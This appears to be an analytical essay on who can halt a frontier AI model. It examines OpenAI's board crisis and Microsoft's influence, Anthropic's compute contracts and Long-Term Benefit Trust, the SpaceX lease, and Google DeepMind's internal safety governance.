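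OpenAI could have made the veto effective by keeping the weights until the board had approved the model, or by sending an encrypted copy and withholding the key. Either step would have delayed Microsoft, which needed the model early to build a product around it. OpenAI could also have objected once it knew about the test, but it was about to receive another $10 billion from Microsoft. That would have been a strong reason to avoid a dispute, though nobody has shown that it is why the board didn't object.

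Microsoft told the British government that it had released Bing's chatbot in stages so that it could fix problems before more people used it. That is a reasonable argument for testing on a small group first, but the chatbot still behaved strangely after its wider launch in February 2023, and Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

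The harm in this case was minor. Testing a model on the public is tolerable if the worst result is a rude chatbot, but not if the model might help somebody make a biological weapon. A board that learned about the release of such a model from users' complaints would be too late to prevent that harm.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday, November 17, 2023, it dismissed Altman by a vote of 4–0. The four directors who voted were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or more of the other three had asked him to collect screenshots as evidence.

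The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the directors acted because of Altman's ordinary dishonesty, not a dispute over AI safety. That seems broadly right, but his statements about safety reviews were among their complaints. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. A part-time board can't oversee safety at a lab if it doesn't believe the person who reports to it.

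Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in support of Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known the dismissal was coming and could not get a clear explanation from the directors. He later called it "amateur city" in court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By the Saturday after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing paperwork for a new company to house Altman's team, California Insider reported.

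The directors spent the weekend negotiating over Altman's return but then appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced a research division for Altman and Brockman to run and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of them had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever voted for his return, and later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

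The table shows what each side had to bargain with.

| | OpenAI's board | Altman and the staff | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal authority | Could dismiss the chief executive | Could resign | Approval rights over some major decisions |
| Compute | None of its own | None of their own | Owned the computers OpenAI used |
| Technology | Controlled the company that owned the models | Knew how to build and improve them | Exclusive licence; some teams had weights |
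| Staff | Could dismiss them but not make them stay | Nearly all threatened to leave | Could hire them |

In Hart and Moore's theory, the owner of a company can dismiss one person and keep the rest. OpenAI's board tried to do this with Altman, but nearly all the other employees threatened to follow him. Employees who leave a company usually lose the use of its machines and inventions, which discourages them from leaving. But OpenAI's staff could have gone to Microsoft, which already owned the computers they worked on and had a licence to the models they had built. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI and its weights but had hardly any staff to run the company or its models.

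Microsoft could therefore strengthen the staff's position just by offering them jobs, without needing to switch off OpenAI's computers. It doesn't seem to have had any contractual right to keep Altman in his job. Nadella testified that a director should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but he was objecting to a lack of courtesy more than to a breach of contract.

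The threat to leave might have been partly a bluff. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Microsoft would have had to hire hundreds of people within weeks. But the directors had little time to find out, and the company could have collapsed if they had wrongly treated the threat as a bluff.

Microsoft also had some influence over who replaced the departing directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. That was legally true, but a board that had just lost a fight with its own staff had good reasons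 to keep its main supplier happy.

### The testimony about Microsoft's control

Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity he had co-founded, and of helping to engineer Altman's return. His lawyers asked about an interview Nadella gave to New York magazine before Altman returned. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all the IP rights and all the capability", and added, "We are below them, above them, around them."

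In May 2026, Nadella told the court that his remark was about the technology, not control over OpenAI. Microsoft's customers were worried that services built on OpenAI's models might stop working, and he wanted them to know that Microsoft could keep the services running.

This explanation is plausible, since businesses were relying on those services and OpenAI seemed close to collapse. But being able to carry on without OpenAI also gives Microsoft strong bargaining power, even if it never orders OpenAI to do anything. It matters for safety too, because closing OpenAI would not by itself have stopped Microsoft from running the copies it already held.

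Witnesses remembered Nadella's role in the crisis differently. McCauley recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella said he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts could be true, because someone in Nadella's position could make his preference clear without demanding anything.

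Other testimony concerned whether the nonprofit could supervise the company it controlled. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Its directors therefore had to rely on OpenAI's managers for information, and McCauley testified that the structure worked only if those managers kept the board informed. Microsoft had its own people inside OpenAI. Nadella testified that it would in future be entitled to place one employee there for every ten OpenAI employees, Piedmont Exedra reported. On this evidence, Microsoft, a supplier, may sometimes have known more about OpenAI than the nonprofit's directors did, and had more real authority as a result.

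David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said the nonprofit had handed over significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was now worth about $200 billion. That is a good answer to the charge that the nonprofit became poorer, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit can stop a model.

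The court never decided whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (WMOT, 2026). The three-year time limit also barred the claim against Microsoft (Tolomia, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). The closest thing to an official answer is still the British competition authority's finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control.

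### Whether a better board would have been enough

Some of the evidence supports a kinder view of Microsoft's part in the crisis. Murati's complaints about Altman had helped the directors build their case, but she backed his return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Without Microsoft's offer, OpenAI's researchers might have taken their knowledge of its most advanced methods to several competitors. Anyone worried about a race between labs should probably prefer that the researchers stayed together.

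On this view, the main problem was the board. Thezvi argues that OpenAI could easily have continued under another chief executive if Altman had not been willing to bring the company down. The directors asked Murati to take over temporarily without telling her why they had dismissed Altman, although much of their information came from her. Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The directors might have kept more of the staff if they had explained themselves on the first day, found a successor who supported the decision and called Nadella beforehand.

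The board's membership was also partly a matter of chance. It once had nine members, and thezvi points out that Altman had let three allies leave without replacing them. If those three had still been voting, the board might never have dismissed him.

All this is convincing about November 2023, but less so about a future decision to halt a model. OpenAI's employees own shares in the company. Kokotajlo's shares were worth about $1.7 million when he left after roughly two years, and they made up most of his wealth. If a board halted a very profitable model, even a careful explanation might not persuade the staff to accept such a large personal loss. A partner with computers and a licence could let them avoid the loss by continuing the work elsewhere.

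A lab could reduce this risk by getting its partner to agree in advance not to run or develop any model that the lab's board had halted. The partner would probably want something valuable in return, and a court might take months to enforce the promise. Still, the agreement would address a weakness that better directors could not fix by themselves. It would also cover cases like the one in India, where OpenAI's board had no authority over the company running the test.

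## Anthropic and its several suppliers

Anthropic has avoided depending on one company as heavily as OpenAI once depended on Microsoft. It rents computers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, and sells Claude through the first three as well as directly. If one supplier makes unreasonable demands, Anthropic can move some of its work to another. But shutting down a dangerous Claude model everywhere may require more companies to act.

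Many of the terms came out in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Before such a sale, an American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its finances, contracts and risks. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it several times in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

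### What the suppliers invest and what Anthropic owes them

The table combines the terms reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Its entries for the Microsoft and Nvidia investments come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Votes | Compute | Spending commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
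| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion in April 2026, on top of earlier money; up to $15 billion more | None; stake limited to 12% | Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110.0 billion, 2026 to 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Google | $10.0 billion under a March 2026 agreement, on top of earlier money; up to $20 billion more | None; stake limited to 14.99% | Google's TPU chips | At least $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
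| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Not reported | Azure data centres | At least $44.9 billion, 2026 to 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Not reported | Chips, through other suppliers | None reported | Not applicable |
| SpaceX | None reported | None reported | Nvidia chips in its Colossus data centres | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

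Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses their computers. It also expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031. Most of its own customers have made no such commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many can cut their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice.

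This makes halting a popular model expensive. Anthropic would immediately lose the model's revenue and still owe the minimum payments, although it could use the idle machines for research or an older model. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments due over the following year. It could have paid those commitments without any revenue, but it would also have had to pay wages and other costs.

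The suppliers' promises of more money also give Anthropic a reason to keep selling. Google's extra $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets. A long halt in sales could delay Google's funding just when Anthropic was earning less. Zinner reports that Anthropic has usually exceeded the targets and had drawn none of this money by the end of June, so the pressure is probably weak for now. Amazon's extra $15 billion arrives in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity covered by their contracts, which ties Anthropic more closely to Amazon.

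Amazon also has an unusual way to collect on $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, it can deduct repayment from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. That makes it easier for Amazon to get its money back in a dispute, but the sum is small beside the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend.

### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google appear to have gained no formal control in return for this money. Amazon has described its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock", in a passage quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The New York Times reported in 2025 on court documents showing that Google had no votes, board seats or board observers. After the public sale, both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class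 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own stake, so the limits protect them, perhaps from regulators, more than they protect Anthropic. But any extra shares would bring them more profit and no more votes. The drug company ALZA, by contrast, was nearly out of cash when it gave Ciba-Geigy 80 percent of the votes. Anthropic needed far more money than ALZA did, but several rich companies were competing to provide it.

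Votes are only one source of influence. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, using information the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. The study found that the cloud providers had obtained shares, some rights to revenue and, to differing degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Consultation rights require a lab to talk to its partner before certain decisions. Control rights can let the partner block a decision, and exclusivity rights limit the lab's dealings with the partner's competitors.

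The FTC staff also found that the labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and could give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Because it often describes terms without identifying the partnership, it does not reliably show which rights Amazon or Google held over Anthropic. Any exclusivity they had did not stop Anthropic from later signing large contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX.

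In 2024 Britain's competition authority, the CMA, looked at Anthropic's two older partnerships, with Amazon and Google. In September it decided that it could not review Amazon's, because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant market. The decision did not settle how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. In November the CMA decided that Google had not gained even material influence over Anthropic, though it later found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

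Both decisions are now old. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, so the turnover argument would probably fail if the CMA looked at Amazon again. The CMA made its finding about Google before the March 2026 investment and the $121.3 billion commitment. A supplier that a lab cannot do without may influence the lab's decisions without any voting rights, but the CMA would have to show that Anthropic could not do without Google.

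### How easily Anthropic could change suppliers

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). By supplying Anthropic, they might also learn enough about its business to improve their own plans. But all three are shareholders in Anthropic and customers for its models, so they would lose money by damaging it.

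Anthropic's main protection is software that divides its work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and the GPUs made by Nvidia and AMD. Without such software, a lab that had written all its code for TPUs could not easily threaten to move to Amazon. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment to build". It saves money every day by sending each job to suitable chips, and it gives Anthropic better alternatives if a supplier raises its prices.

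But the software is useful in a dispute only if another supplier has spare machines. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before. The increase gives some idea of how much it costs to get compute at short notice.

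Some of the alternative computing capacity Anthropic has arranged may never become available. Its commitments to all suppliers total about $895.4 billion, but about $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions such as the supplier securing financing or a building, or falls under contracts that include a right to terminate. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion would be due after September 2027.

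Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centres that other companies find, power and manage. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and may provide up to $42 billion in financing. The companies managing the data centres could still cut off the electricity, but they would not have a competing model to sell.

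Anthropic's several suppliers put it in a stronger position than a lab with one provider, but it could not replace Amazon or Google quickly. Each has a contract worth more than $100 billion, and each supplies chips that nobody else makes. Losing either would probably mean slower service, delayed training and higher prices for several months.

### Where Claude's weights are

Anthropic is the host when it runs Claude itself on rented machines, but the cloud services differ from one another, as the next table shows.

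| Where a customer gets Claude | Host | Who controls access to that copy's weights | Who can withdraw a version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own app or API | Anthropic, on rented machines | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS; Anthropic can ask, and may have a right to insist |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon could block customers' accounts |
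| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google; Anthropic can ask, and may have a right to insist |
| Microsoft Foundry, at its launch in 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft could remove it from its catalogue |

Anthropic cannot enter the AWS accounts that hold Bedrock's copies of Claude, so it cannot delete an old version there on its own. Google's documentation describes Claude as a fully managed service, which means Google runs the machines and the customer only sends requests. Google also publishes its own retirement dates for partners' models.

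When Microsoft first added Claude to Foundry, its service for businesses that build AI products, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft provided access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. By contrast, Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights under a licence that lasts through 2032.

Retiring an old model version normally takes months, because customers need time to test the replacement. An emergency withdrawal would have to happen within hours. The technical documents do not establish whether Anthropic can demand that AWS or Google withdraw a model this quickly, or what happens if they refuse. Both would have good reasons to agree, since they want Anthropic's next model and could be liable if they kept selling one that Anthropic had called dangerous.

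A provider that hosts the model could halt it without Anthropic's agreement, but modifying it would be harder. AWS has allowed customers to fine-tune at least one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, on Bedrock, so the tools for modifying a Claude model exist. But that service trained a separate copy for each customer under terms Anthropic had accepted, and it did not give AWS permission to change Claude for everybody.

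Encryption could divide control more clearly between the lab and the cloud provider. In 2025 Anthropic published research on confidential inference, in which data stays encrypted except inside a small, protected part of the computer. If a lab protected its weights this way and kept the key, a cloud provider could run the model but could not read or copy the weights. The lab could also disable the model on those machines by refusing to release the key the next time they started, though the provider could still shut them down.

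### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's directors would have the final say over most of its dealings with suppliers, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes the trust as a group of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds this power through a special share, called Class T, that earns no profit.

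Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

The trust can influence suppliers only through the board. It could elect directors who would refuse a new contract, ask for better safety terms or order managers to halt a model. But those directors could not cancel the minimum payments to Amazon just because the trustees disliked the contract, and the trust could not order AWS to delete its copies of Claude. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Advance notice of a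 huge computing contract could be useful, but it would not let the trust block the contract.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have power that competes with the trust's, through a company they own. It holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would then run Anthropic, but he sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

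The trustees lose no money when Anthropic delays a model, an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which owned 26 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring. But to stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them. Many of Anthropic's employees also own shares, so a board that stopped a profitable model could face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

### The SpaceX lease

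Anthropic and SpaceX can leave their contract fairly easily, unlike Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google, which are hard for either side to escape. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

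By June the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs in two data centres, and by October the two companies had more than doubled the eventual monthly payment. The table is based on the comparison in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
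| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the deal's short term was SpaceX's idea because "we might need the compute back at some point". According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk also said that the companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. SpaceX trains its own models, so it could use the chips itself. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce.

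These conditions favor hold-up. Once Anthropic has customers whose requests depend on Colossus, SpaceX can give notice and offer to withdraw the notice for more money. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on all of its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about $3.3 billion a month. At full capacity, SpaceX alone would cost it almost as much.

SpaceX would also have a lot to lose. A customer listed only as Customer B provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX might find a replacement, but it would need one able to pay more than $3 billion a month. Anthropic has reason to give notice because short-term compute costs more than its other supplies. Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops when cheaper capacity arrives.

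By October the two companies had also agreed to periods in which neither could leave. These protect Anthropic for several months, but not for the whole term. Once they end, either company can threaten to leave, and the one with the better alternative in 2027 will probably get the better deal.

### Whether 90 days is long enough to move

Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia chips elsewhere, so copying the weights and installing its software would probably take much less than 90 days. Finding the machines could take longer. Anthropic signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025, but the period for its minimum payments began a year later. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic announced a deal with AMD in July 2026 for up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, roughly six months to a year after the announcement.

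Colossus 1 shows that a move can be faster. SpaceX had spare capacity, and Anthropic began paying for it the same month it announced the deal. So 90 days may be plenty if another company has hundreds of thousands of idle GPUs, but far too short if Anthropic has to wait for a new data centre.

The direct cost is also uncertain. At full capacity, 90 days of service from SpaceX would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion. If equivalent machines elsewhere cost 20 percent more, for example, Anthropic would pay about $620 million more a month. This figure excludes engineers' time, lost sales and any delay to a training run. Anthropic could probably afford the extra rent, but a shortage of machines would hurt it more because it might have to limit customers' use of Claude while competitors kept selling.

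### Musk's right "to reclaim the compute"

Musk has publicly claimed that SpaceX also had a right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. On its face, this is the clearest example of a cloud provider reserving the power to act against a dangerous model. In an emergency, this right would matter more than the 90-day notice period, which is too long to wait while a model is helping someone attack a power grid.

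The passages that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the companies' filings cover price, capacity and notice, but do not mention such a right. The agreements themselves might contain one, but SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk's statement is therefore evidence of what he thinks SpaceX may do, but only weakly supports the claim that Anthropic agreed to it.

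If the clause exists, its effect would depend largely on who decides whether Claude has harmed humanity. "Harm to humanity" is as hard to define as AGI was in the old clause between Microsoft and OpenAI. People could disagree about whether it covered a single cyberattack, a large loss of jobs or only a catastrophe.

SpaceX would be a poor judge of this because it sells a competing model, Grok, and might want the chips back for its own research or a higher-paying customer. Accusing Anthropic of harm could let SpaceX end the deal even in the months when neither side may give notice. Anthropic could sue, but it would lose the machines before a court decided.

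Even if SpaceX were justified in using the right and shut down the copies of the model running in Colossus, Anthropic would still have the weights and could run them on machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers might notice slower answers or lower usage limits. SpaceX controls its own computers, but nothing in the published terms gives it a say over the weights.

Reclaiming the compute could have more effect on a model still in training. A large training run needs many chips working together, so losing them might delay a dangerous model by months. Losing the chips could also pressure Anthropic to fix a problem, or draw a government's attention to it. But SpaceX might then use the chips to train its own model, and the public would benefit only if that model was safer.

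### Many suppliers and many hosts

A dangerous model is harder to stop everywhere when more companies host it. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 95 percent chance of stopping the model promptly, and that the hosts' failures are independent. With four hosts, the chance that all of them stop it promptly is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The last column shows the opposite calculation, which assumes that each host is also a separate supplier with a 5 percent chance of cutting off the lab in a dispute.

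| Number of hosts | All stop the model promptly | At least one keeps running it | All cut off the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% | Less than 0.001% |

With four suppliers, the lab has almost no chance of losing them all at once, but nearly one in five attempts to halt the model leaves it running somewhere. How much that matters depends on the danger. If a model gives bad medical advice, stopping three of the four hosts may prevent most of the harm. If it can help somebody design a biological weapon, one remaining host may be enough, especially if users can switch to it within minutes.

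The numbers are invented, and the assumption that failures are independent is probably wrong. A shortage of chips could lead several suppliers to raise their prices together, so the risk in the last column is too low. In the other direction, Anthropic could tell every host to withdraw a model at once, and none would have to work out separately whether it was dangerous. If the instruction went out correctly with probability 0.99 and each of the four hosts then obeyed with probability 0.99, all four would stop about 95 percent of the time.

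The events of June 2026 support this reply. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, even though Amazon was selling Fable 5 through Bedrock. But Anthropic did so because of a government order, and providers might respond more slowly to a request from Anthropic alone. An instruction may also be harder to carry out on a customer's own system, such as a classified government network.

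A lab worried about both hold-up and safety could rent computers from many companies but let few of them run its models. Anthropic can run its own service on machines rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and still stop it with one command, because it operates all the machines itself. Renting from SpaceX makes Anthropic less dependent on the other three without adding a company that must agree to a halt. Claude Platform on AWS has a similar advantage over Bedrock, since Amazon handles the customers' accounts while Anthropic runs the model.

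That solution works only if the lab wants the halt. If Anthropic refused to stop a model that others believed was dangerous, no single supplier could stop it. Amazon could close Bedrock and switch off the machines it rents to Anthropic, but Anthropic would move what it could to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. All of its large suppliers would have to act together, and each would gain business by being the last to cut Anthropic off.

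## When one company owns both: Google DeepMind and its imitators

Google trains Gemini, designs many of the chips it runs on and owns the data centres that hold them. In Hart and Moore's theory, two assets should have one owner when they are of little use apart. No cloud provider can threaten to cut Google off, and Google's lab cannot take its models to another company's computers. But Google also doesn't need any other company's agreement to release a model. Before selling their London lab to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly tried to limit Google's power over their most dangerous technology.

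### DeepMind's attempts to stay independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google paid $600 million for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported at the time, citing The Information, that Google was creating an ethics board as part of the deal.

About five years later, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, citing an anonymous person familiar with the sale. The agreement gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the lab ever created it, so that Google could not take it over alone. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

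If this is right, Google bought all of DeepMind without getting the residual control right over AGI, the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. The agreement would also have had the same weakness as OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft, because somebody would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. The companies have not published the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions, so outsiders can't tell whether Google could replace the board's members or whether the board ever made a decision.

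DeepMind was in a poor position to defend such rights. In 2017 it lost £282 million and earned £54 million from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. An owner can pressure such a lab through its budget without breaking any agreement. But Hassabis had the loyalty of his researchers, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple.

DeepMind's health division was an early test. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The hospitals could still refuse because they had their own contracts, and DeepMind told Hodson that none would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

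The division's independent review panel had less power, since it could criticise decisions but not stop them. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and valued the members' freedom to speak openly.

The founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). A review board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the work instead. Google had little reason to agree, since it had paid for the research for seven years and AI was becoming central to its business.

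In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* reported that Hassabis would lead the combined group, called Google DeepMind. The merger gave him more influence within Google but also made his lab responsible for the models in Google's products. The table separates what the companies have published from what only the press has reported.

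| Date | Promise or change | Evidence | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 2014 sale | Ethics board to control AGI | Press reports, partly from anonymous sources | No published record of any decision |
| 2016 | No link between patient data and Google | Suleyman's public statement | Google absorbed the health division in 2018 |
| 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Google's published AI Principles | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
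| Until 2021 | Talks on a separate legal structure | Press reports | Google ended the talks |
| 2023 | Merger with Google Brain | Google's announcement | One lab for research and products |
| August 2026 | Head of the lab reports directly to Google's chief executive | Published staff memos | Hassabis became chair and adviser |

Google made the weapons pledge in public and later removed it, which it could do because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. That is a reason not to rely on merger promises, even without the press reports. The reports are consistent with each other.

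### Who can halt Gemini

*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the August memos from Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and oversee Gemini's development, the Gemini app and frontier research. He reports to Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu can presumably stop a training run or withdraw a model, and Pichai can overrule him. Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors, and they answer to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of Alphabet's votes.

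The change may have been smaller than it looked. *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers) reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had real authority before he had formal authority. Engineers at the lab still told Nolan (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

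Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough. Staff test whether the model has reached any "critical capability levels", at which it could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. One such level is the ability to give substantial help with a major cyberattack. If a model reaches a level, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must then agree before Google releases the model outside the company.

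Google DeepMind doesn't name this body or give its members or voting rules. The February 2025 version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) was more specific. It listed three internal bodies as examples of those that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The 2026 version adds a section on governance, but it mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

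The required approval also covers less than it might seem to.

| Stage | Must the governance function accept the remaining risk? |
| --- | --- |
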